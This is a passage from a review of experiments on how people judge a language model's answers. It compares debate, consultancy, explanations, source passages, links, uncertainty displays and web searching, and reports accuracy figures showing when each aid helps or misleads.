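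Opposing arguments improved overall accuracy more in an experiment on claims about COVID-19. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, with copies of GPT-4o as advocates. Judges could question the advocates over three rounds, and the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

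Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions. Consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%, also over 448 sessions. Judges with mainstream views gained about 7 points from debate and lost about 7 from consultancy. Sceptical judges gained 7 points from debate and 5 from consultancy, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

The consultancy results are discouraging about the value of questioning. Judges were free to question the consultant, but when they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it only 49.3% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that judges who start out less confident benefit more from debate. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Among judges with low initial confidence, 76.7% were right after debate and 56.4% after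 consultancy.

The two experiments' results seem to differ on how much opposing arguments help, but much of the difference may come from how often the single source was wrong. Based on Rahman's published results, judges were right in about 84% of consultancy sessions when the consultant was right and in about 37% when it was wrong. In Recchia's experiment, the figures were 82% and 38%, so people told right advice from wrong about equally well in both.

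If Rahman's consultant had been right three quarters of the time, as Recchia's model was, and judges had behaved as they did in the study, consultancy would have produced about 72% accuracy, slightly more than debate. On these figures, debate produces higher accuracy only when the consultant is right less than about 70% of the time.

That estimate may not apply to ordinary chat, because Rahman's consultant had to argue for whichever side the researchers assigned, while a user's chat model normally chooses its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats a consultant that chooses its own side as a fairer comparison, because it does not have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Such a consultant's mistakes may also be harder or easier to detect than mistakes in arguments for an assigned side. For a user with a fairly reliable model, seeing arguments for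 both answers is probably most useful when there is already some reason to doubt the model's answer.

### Having a model imitate the questioning

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether a participant's way of questioning would work without the participant. They gave GPT-3.5 one of the participant's conversations and told it to imitate the participant's strategy by writing a similar conversation about a new question, then choosing an answer. They did this for every participant on 72 questions, always using a conversation on the same topic as the new question. Without a conversation to imitate, GPT-3.5 got 75% of these questions right.

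Participants could earn a £6 bonus if their methods raised that score by at least 10 percentage points. None did, though one came very close, at 84.9%. The best of 192 scores on only 72 questions is probably partly due to luck, and the researchers do not report testing this person's methods on a new set of questions.

The participant held particularly long conversations with the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that imitating them simply gave GPT-3.5 more opportunity to reconsider its first answer, as telling a model to think step by step does. If so, the improvement came from extra reasoning by the model, not from a better way to tell true claims from false ones. Many current models already reason at length before they answer, so a user who copied this approach today would probably gain less.

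## Explanations and source passages as aids to checking

A user who doesn't want a long conversation has to judge a model's answer by the material that comes with it, which is usually an explanation and, in many products, links to sources. Researchers compare these aids by giving people the same answers with different supporting material and counting how many right and wrong answers they accept.

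### Explanations and links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Participants' answers matched ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where that reply was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Only 3 of 47 final answers changed, all from wrong to right. Checking sources seemed to help more. Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong reply from ChatGPT, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the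 board wrong, and the participant believed its answer until a source showed the mistake.

To test these impressions, the researchers ran an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A prepared reply from a fictional assistant appeared beside each question. Half the replies were wrong, and participants did not find out which. Each reply came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the assistant's.

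| What came with the answer | Matched a right answer (%) | Matched a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. Many participants would have picked the wrong answer without help, so the differences between rows matter more than the percentages themselves. An explanation alone raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

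Most people got this benefit while using the links little or not at all. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may reflect how careful they were. Some also treated the presence of links as a sign of quality, and 29 wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had none. The links in this experiment were all real and relevant, but links from a chat model may not be, so this shortcut is risky.

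People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, each within a single short paragraph. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident on three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

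### Reasoning steps and confident wording

A model's explanation can be a list of steps, a summary or an argument for one side, and it can sound more or less certain. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people six factual questions, each with an answer and step-by-step reasoning. They planted an error in half of the reasoning and ended some of it with a sentence expressing certainty or hesitation. In their published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer is "no" in both versions, but the flawed reasoning first places Miami in California.

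Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the reasoning ended confidently, 91% when it ended without comment and 84% when it ended hesitantly. The closing sentence was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, yet it changed acceptance by 12 points, compared with 8 for a planted error. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

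Every answer in that experiment came with reasoning, so it cannot show whether reasoning makes people accept more answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included a group that saw only the answer. In that study, 125 high school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, but they knew enough science to follow an explanation. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

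The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. One group saw the full reasoning and another saw a summary, which is closer to what the largest AI companies show their users. Two more groups saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

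| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers, as a share of those accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The researchers' own measure of false trust, shown in the last column, was highest for people who saw no explanation. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgments. Differences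 of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, and all the differences between those figures are smaller than that.

More worryingly, participants' sense of having followed an explanation was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written that argument afterwards. They said the same of the full reasoning in only 56.5% of cases. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of the answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

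### Deliberately wrong explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations designed to make wrong answers convincing. They had a Llama model explain right and wrong answers to MMLU questions. For the wrong answers, it used persuasive devices such as citations, statistics, equations and flattery, and the researchers discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy. Then 205 people each rated their trust in 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7.

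Average trust was 4.38 for wrong answers and 4.75 for right ones. Participants said they relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of their ratings, and in those ratings they trusted wrong answers (4.53) nearly as much as right ones (4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, the gap was much wider, with 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The researchers did not record whether people would have acted on the answers.

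The results varied by subject:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 |

People trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business, and also on hard questions in general, where trust averaged 4.72 for wrong answers and 4.52 for right ones. On easy questions, it averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. Explanations that cited studies and statistics in a neutral tone tended to earn the most trust, while emotional or flattering ones earned less. Readers therefore have reason to look up a cited source, because the citation alone makes a false answer more believable.

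### Why the 2022 participants distrusted long reasoning

Participants in the 2022 experiment doubted the model's long reasoning, but many people in later studies found length reassuring. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that users overestimate a model's accuracy, especially when its explanations are longer. In Palod's experiment, people accepted 64.5% of all answers when they saw the full reasoning and 57.3% when they saw only the answer. *Explaining Too Much?* reports that summaries of a model's reasoning raised people's trust without improving their performance. People using a model that displayed long, wordy reasoning did worse than those who saw only answers.

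Feedback is a likely reason for the difference. Participants in the 2022 study saw the correct answer after each of 100 questions, so they could see when long arguments led to wrong answers. Kim's participants received no feedback. The 2022 model also reasoned badly enough that its mistakes were easy to find. If people learn to distrust long reasoning mainly by seeing it fail, someone new to a model will probably not distrust it at first.

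Fan's results also complicate the other half of the 2022 habit, trusting the model's facts. Participants rated wrong explanations in mathematics and logic one point lower than right ones, probably because a reader can sometimes see that one line does not follow from the last. By contrast, a false statement about a hormone looks much like a true one. But participants marked down wrong explanations in history and law, which also depend on facts, about as much as those in mathematics. Readers' knowledge of the subject may matter more than whether an explanation consists of facts or reasoning.

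### Passages in place of explanations

A system can show the text that should support an answer instead of arguing for the answer. In an early comparison, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 online workers check factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. People who read explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. Showing people one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people using search results. Adding explanations to the search results did not help either.

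Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the same choice on a common office task: checking tables of details that AI has extracted from documents. Researchers and lawyers increasingly use AI this way. In the experiment, 162 people checked 15 entries about three articles on threatened animals. The entries included details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% were wrong.

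One group had the whole article. Another had the three paragraphs that a standard search method found to best match the words of the entry. The third had a language model's explanation. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the entries were wrong.

| Aid | Seconds per judgment | Judged correctly (%) | Entries accepted (%) | Wrong entries accepted (%) | Right entries rejected (%) |
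|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 26 | 9 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 | 19 | 16 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 60 | 2 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes. People given explanations approved nearly every entry and missed well over half of the errors. People given passages caught about four in five errors but rejected about one in six correct entries. They also took about 13 seconds less per entry than people given the whole article.

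The comparison somewhat disadvantaged explanations because the researchers had told the model to justify each entry, right or wrong, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. The participants had read that a different AI would check the entry and explain whether it was correct. A model with neutral instructions might have misled them less often. But users make much the same request as the researchers did when they ask a chat model why its answer is right.

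The explanations also increased people's trust in the tool that had filled in the table. People who read them rated their trust in its entries at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those given the article and 4.3 for those given passages, although the entries came from the same source in every group.

Passages worked best for simple entries, such as a location or the name of a technology, though all three groups were about equally accurate on these. On harder entries, which listed several threats or summarised a finding, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain all the evidence needed to check a summary of a whole article.

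### Nine kinds of help from one fact-checker

Neither experiment shows which part of an explanation causes the harm. To find out, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave different people different parts of a single AI fact-checker's work. They started with 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

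The fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as its confidence.

The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could do their own research but worked without the fact-checker's help, were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on 60.5%, while a majority vote of the people was right on 71.3%. Using people for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy on the whole set, better than either alone.

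The researchers then asked whether the fact-checker could help people with the very sentences it handled worst. They compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of its output:

- Search results, with short snippets from each page.
- Search results and the selected quotations.
- Six combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence score. Quotations and search results came with the reasoning.
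- Two full checks side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

Individuals working unaided were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. The group with search results and quotations reached 73.3%, the only significant improvement over the unaided group. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the opposing checks. The six combinations scored between the unaided group and the group with quotations.

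The table shows why. It gives the percentage of sentences that people judged correctly, split by whether the fact-checker was right. The 45% figure is an estimate based on the other numbers in its row.

| Help | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86 | 45 | 69.8 |

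People who saw the reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the fact-checker was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. People who saw only the search results and quotations gained 8 points when it was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. Warnings on the screen that the verdict might be incorrect did not prevent the loss. Even when the researchers offered to double the pay of anyone who judged at least 80% of sentences correctly, people who saw the reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people on sentences the fact-checker had got wrong.

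The overall ranking is less certain than this pattern. The group with quotations did significantly better than the group with opposing checks and the group with only a verdict and confidence score, but its lead over the other groups that had help could be due to chance. The researchers also compared nine kinds of help with no help, which makes it more likely that one would look useful by chance.

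A follow-up with 264 people gave stronger support. This time, enough people judged each sentence to allow a majority vote, and they saw search results and quotations. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. With the fact-checker judging the rest, accuracy on the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people judged the uncertain sentences. The increase looks small because the uncertain sentences made up only 15% of the set.

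Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again, and in a later round the quotations no longer helped more practised people. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably inflates the combined scores slightly.

### A conclusion to accept or material to judge

An explanation usually includes its conclusion. A careful reader can test each step, but agreeing takes less effort, and nothing on the screen shows whether the reader has checked. A source passage leaves the reader to compare it with the claim before reaching a conclusion. Irons and colleagues connect this difference with older research on automation, which found that people often do better when a machine gathers information for them, but tend to pay less attention to the details and miss more of the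 machine's errors when it also recommends a decision.

The DeepMind experiment supports this account fairly directly, because people judged the sentences the fact-checker got wrong less accurately when its reasoning and verdict accompanied the quotations. A verdict lowered accuracy on those sentences when it came with reasoning or a confidence score, but neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict lowered it significantly. People may find a bare verdict easy to dismiss and need some apparent grounds before they adopt it over their own opinion.

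Quotations can also remain useful when the reasoning is wrong. In one published example, the fact-checker considers whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. According to the passages it quotes, adults need 40 milligrams a day and 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams. Suppose it had misread the second figure as 5.88 and called the claim inaccurate. Someone reading the verdict and the reasoning might have accepted the mistake, but someone reading only the quotations would still have had the right numbers.

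A chat user can use this arrangement by asking for the relevant passages before asking for an answer. The user can then form an opinion before reading the model's answer, much as the 2022 participants did when they asked for definitions first.

### Where passages fall short

Passages take time to read. In Irons's experiment, they were quicker to use than a whole article but slower than an explanation. In the DeepMind experiment, every kind of help made people slower than working unaided, and search results alone took longest. Links take more effort because the reader has to open a page and find the relevant part, so a quotation on the screen is more likely to be read. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when links were added to a bare answer, people took about 11 seconds longer if the answer was right and 30 seconds longer if it was wrong, even though most never clicked.

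The passages may also be the wrong ones. Irons's search method looked for paragraphs that shared words with the entry, so it could miss evidence that used different words. Readers apparently tended to reject an entry when they found no support for it, which helps if the entry is false but not if the search has missed the right paragraph. This may be why people with passages rejected so many right entries. A genuine passage can also seem to support a wrong answer, as with the fragments that the trained Llama 2 model picked out for its readers. The Australian search method only matched words, so it had not learned what readers like. The DeepMind team used a scorer trained on people's preferences to pick which of the fact-checker's outputs to show, but those people had been taught to check facts. Both results may be too optimistic about a model that has learned to please less careful readers.

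The benefit of withholding an explanation also depends on how often the model is right. Kim's assistant was wrong half the time, and people answered 52.6% of the questions correctly with links alone and 47.7% with an explanation alone. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, the scores would be about 69% with links alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Under the same assumption, explanations would overtake links once the assistant was right about 75% of the time.

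The same is true of the table-checking task. If only 5% of the entries were wrong, people with explanations would judge about 95% correctly and people with passages about 84%, but those with explanations would still miss three in five errors. Someone sorting articles for background reading might prefer the explanations, but someone checking drug doses would do better with the passages, despite the false alarms.

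These calculations assume that people would not change their behaviour as the assistant improved, which is doubtful. They also show how much accuracy people can lose by doubting correct answers. Someone who copied every answer from an assistant that is right 90% of the time would score 90%, far above what Kim's participants would have reached with any of the aids.

For some questions, such as new physics problems like those in Palod's experiment, no useful source passage exists, so users have to follow the reasoning or test the answer another way. One alternative is to show them arguments for and against the answer. This led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in Palod's experiment and reduced over-reliance in Si's, but the two opposing checks in the DeepMind experiment did not improve accuracy. Those checks were about twice as long as the next longest form of help, and many people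 may have skipped them.

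## Checking answers against outside sources

In those experiments, an assistant supplied the passages and links. Most users can also leave the chat and search for themselves, which the rules of the 2022 experiment did not allow. Searching can protect people from a model's mistakes only if they do it when the model is wrong and recognize the evidence against it.

### What people say about checking

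In December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). Among the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

A quarter said they decided whether to check an answer by how much a mistake would matter. One person checked facts for university essays but trusted the model fully "if it's ok to be wrong". Others checked only when an answer seemed strange, and one of them described following a "gut instinct". Another person considered the possible harm, how well they could judge the answer from their own knowledge, and how illogical it sounded.

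The harm an error could cause is a sensible guide to which answers to check, because checking a trivial fact takes about as long as checking a drug dose. A feeling that something is off is less reliable, since a fluent false answer may not cause one. Of the respondents who had noticed a hallucination (a false but plausible statement by a model), 58% said that poor quality had alerted them to it, but they could not report the hallucinations they had missed.

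These answers may overstate how much people check. Ryser and colleagues recruited respondents partly through their university and LinkedIn. Some who said they always verified the model's output also admitted relying on its summaries without question. The researchers cite a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

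### What people do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers instead of asking them how they did it. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with four options and an answer from the chatbot. The chatbot's first answer was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could click a button to open a page of Google results, and could also use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

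Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 (27%) did so for only some questions. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people (58%) described checking under certain conditions. Some of them may have been selective in using other AI tools, but many seem to have done the same thing on every question.

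They had little reason to do otherwise in the experiment, because every question had the same reward of 10 pence. Ryser's respondents were describing daily life, where some mistakes matter much more than others.

There was no measurable difference in how often people checked other sources when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. Half the participants had a version that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and they checked about as often as the rest. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were roughly twice as high, although their accuracy was not significantly lower.

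Trust in chatbots mattered much more. The researchers estimated that someone who scored about one point higher on a seven-point trust scale had around one fifteenth the odds of opening a non-AI website. People were also somewhat more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot.

Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people already had before the study, but they measured it after the questions. Anyone who had searched might have just discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, so part of the link could exist because checking lowered people's trust. The sample is also unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

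### Showing people how unsure the model is

An interface could flag answers that need checking for people who don't notice on their own. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or use a search panel, and the software logged both.

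One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. Another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score on each. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| Display | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct overall (%) | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 4.25 |
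| One score | 76.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 4.09 |
| Diagram with scores | 82.0 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 64.8 | 4.16 |

No display made people significantly more accurate. Shading raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, and people agreed more with both its right and wrong answers. When only a few words on a page are red, people may assume they can trust the rest.

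The diagram led people to check less. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarized "all key information".

Some of the searches they skipped were probably unnecessary. People with the diagram searched on about 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right. For people without scores, the two rates did not differ significantly. The diagram may therefore have helped people choose when to search, but they still accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no scores.

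The displays differed in layout as well as detail, so the arguments in the diagram may have mattered more than the numbers. The scores were also imperfect. The model had rated its own answers for two of the displays, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left in cases where it was confident and wrong. Better scores might do more to help people decide what to check.

### Whether checking goes with better answers

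People who searched more did not reliably answer better. One of Villavicencio's participants reported verifying everything carefully and being very confident, but got half the questions right. In Yazan's data, people who consulted more AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, were more accurate, but people who visited more ordinary websites were not.

Yazan and colleagues suggest using other AI tools to verify answers, but their own analysis gives reasons for caution. Although people who generally visited more AI sources answered more questions correctly, visiting more AI sources than usual made no difference to accuracy within each person's six questions.

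If the extra tools had supplied the right answers, accuracy should have risen on the questions where people used them most. People who habitually consult several tools may also be more careful or better at judging what they read. But comparing each person's answers across questions could hide a real benefit if people turned to another tool mainly when they were struggling. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to use a second tool and others to go without one.

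The association between consulting more AI tools and answering correctly was also clearer when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the association was not statistically significant. Checking a second tool may have helped people confirm good answers more than it helped them spot bad ones.

The questions made web search unusually hard, so the result doesn't prove that searching is useless. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognize themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but the chatbot's answer was Asian elephants, which passed a similar test in 2006. The elephant study became more famous, and many websites wrongly call it the first.

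Checking looked more useful in the earlier experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link were right more often than those who didn't. But people also chose whether to click in that experiment, so neither experiment directly measures the effect of checking.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task reliably, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions on the web. Each freelancer did about 16 hours of research and earned at least $840. Participants in the researchers' other experiment could only question the model.

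The two-option questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban. Experts helped reword the law and surgery questions so that pasting a question into a search engine would not reveal the answer. For each question, participants stated how likely each option was, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, and stated their probabilities again. They then searched for the answer without using AI and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now long out of date, was right on 75% of the questions. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

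Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. This group got 73% right, and the group without the questions got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who copied GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%.

The research questions may have hurt performance somewhat. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the questions did significantly worse (72% against 74%). The researchers then offered the remaining 39 people $15 for each correct answer and let them stop early or continue past 20 minutes. The difference disappeared in that round, but the group was smaller and the pay and time rules had also changed.

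A separate group of 10 people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores were much more spread out. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others got 50% and 58%. One possible reason is that seeing an AI answer pulls everyone towards the model's own accuracy, which helps people who are weak at research and holds back those who are strong at it. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. Their average could easily be off by eight points in either direction.

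### How checking can strengthen a wrong belief

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative. But careful research should lower confidence in a wrong answer on average, and confidence rose even among participants who stood to earn $15 for being right.

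Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suspect that participants became more confident in the conclusion of GPT-4's answer whenever they found support for any of its claims.

This can happen even if every fact they find is true. Suppose an answer contains four background claims, which would be true whichever option was correct, and a fifth claim that decides between the options. Two users each start out 75% sure of the answer and confirm all four background claims. The first correctly remains 75% sure. The second mistakenly treats each confirmation as twice as likely if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Both then find that the search contradicts the deciding claim, which happens nine times as often with wrong answers as with right ones. The table shows how sure each user would be (in per cent).

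| Stage of the search | Reader who discounts background | Reader who counts it as support |
|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 75 | 75 |
| After confirming four background claims | 75 | 98 |
| After finding the deciding claim contradicted | 25 | 84 |

Both readers found the same evidence, including evidence that the answer was wrong, but only one of them would reject the answer. Someone who ran out of time before reaching the deciding claim would be even worse off, because they would be nearly certain without having any relevant evidence.

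A small increase in confidence can be reasonable, because a model that gets the background right may know the subject. Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because websites may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, as with the elephants. Comparing these results with the unaided group's results on the same questions would help to separate the two explanations.

Misleading websites are a problem outside such experiments too. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on news, published in 2024, in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

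### Checking the claim that decides

A user with limited time should therefore look for the claim that would be false if another answer were right. For example, one of Recchia's questions asks for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differ in only one word, *klaku* in option A and *krixa* in option B. GPT-4 chose A and explained that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream".

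Two of GPT-4's six research questions were about what these words mean. Another was whether the opening words correctly translate "At the funeral, I". Both options open with the same words, so confirming that translation would make GPT-4's explanation look better without favouring A over B. In a screen recording, one participant took a more direct approach and typed both words into a search engine. The first result was a dictionary entry that defined *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling.

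The same method works on the question about mirrors. A search for elephants and mirrors finds a study in which an elephant recognized itself, which seems to support the chatbot's answer. But the question is which animal was first, so the user needs the dates of the studies on elephants and other animals.

When a question comes without answer options, the user has to think of an alternative answer before looking for what distinguishes it from the model's. For example, if the model's answer is that a contract is void because one party was under 18, the user can search for conditions that would make it valid anyway.

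None of these studies tested this advice directly, but the rise in confidence after research and experts' ratings of GPT-4's research questions both support it. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, the experts judged that only 28 of its 72 research questions would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, including only 22 of the 43 it had marked as high priority. Every set of six contained at least one helpful question, but participants had to work out which. Participants with the research questions also became less confident in GPT-4's right answers than people without them did, and no less confident in its wrong ones.

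Checking every claim in an answer does not replace finding the important one. Recchia and colleagues also built a program that split a model's answer into separate facts, searched the web for each, and gave the results to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, for a final verdict. The program did no better than asking a model the question directly.

### Forming a view before reading the answer

The other way to limit confirmation bias is to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, though the evidence for this is mixed. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and others, who found that making people think for themselves, for example by having them decide before they saw an AI system's answer, can reduce over-reliance. But in the later experiment with GPT-4o on exam questions, people who first tried each question alone finished within about three points of those who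 went straight to the model.

Everyone in Recchia's web experiment also gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, and their confidence in its wrong answers still rose. But they had not yet done any research, and few knew anything about surgery or Lojban. People who are guessing have little reason to resist a detailed argument. They might have more reason after a few minutes of searching, but none of these experiments had people search before reading the model's answer.

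Users who compare a model's answers with their own research can see which questions need more work. Suppose a person's research is right 73% of the time on two-option questions, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two will agree on about 61% of the questions, and the shared answer will be right 89% of the time. When they disagree, the model will be right about 53% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if the user reads the model's answer first and it influences their research.

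In practice, people and models make some of the same errors, because models learn from many of the websites that people search. Agreement would therefore be somewhat less reliable than calculated here. If a better model were right 95% of the time and the person still 73%, the model would be right in 88% of their disagreements. A user who disagrees with such a model has good reason to check the deciding claim again, but not to overrule the model after one search.

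## How experience with a model changes trust

When users disagree with a model, they usually rely mainly on past experience with it to decide how much weight to give its answer. The 2022 participants had an unusual amount of this experience because they saw the right answer after each of a hundred questions. Their habits may not all have come from that practice, since the researchers had recommended some of them beforehand.

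### Advice given and habits reported

In their published instructions for QuALITY, Bowman and colleagues warned participants that the assistant alone would get "less than three quarters right" and suggested several ways to use it. The table compares their suggestions with the habits they later reported.

| Way of using the model | In the printed instructions | Among the reported habits |
|---|---|---|
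| Ask for quotations and search for them | Yes | Yes |
| Reset the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Ask for arguments for and against each option | Yes | No |
| Ask the model to criticise its earlier replies | Yes | No |
| Have the model play one of the characters | Yes | No |
| Ask for facts and definitions before the whole question | Partly | Yes |
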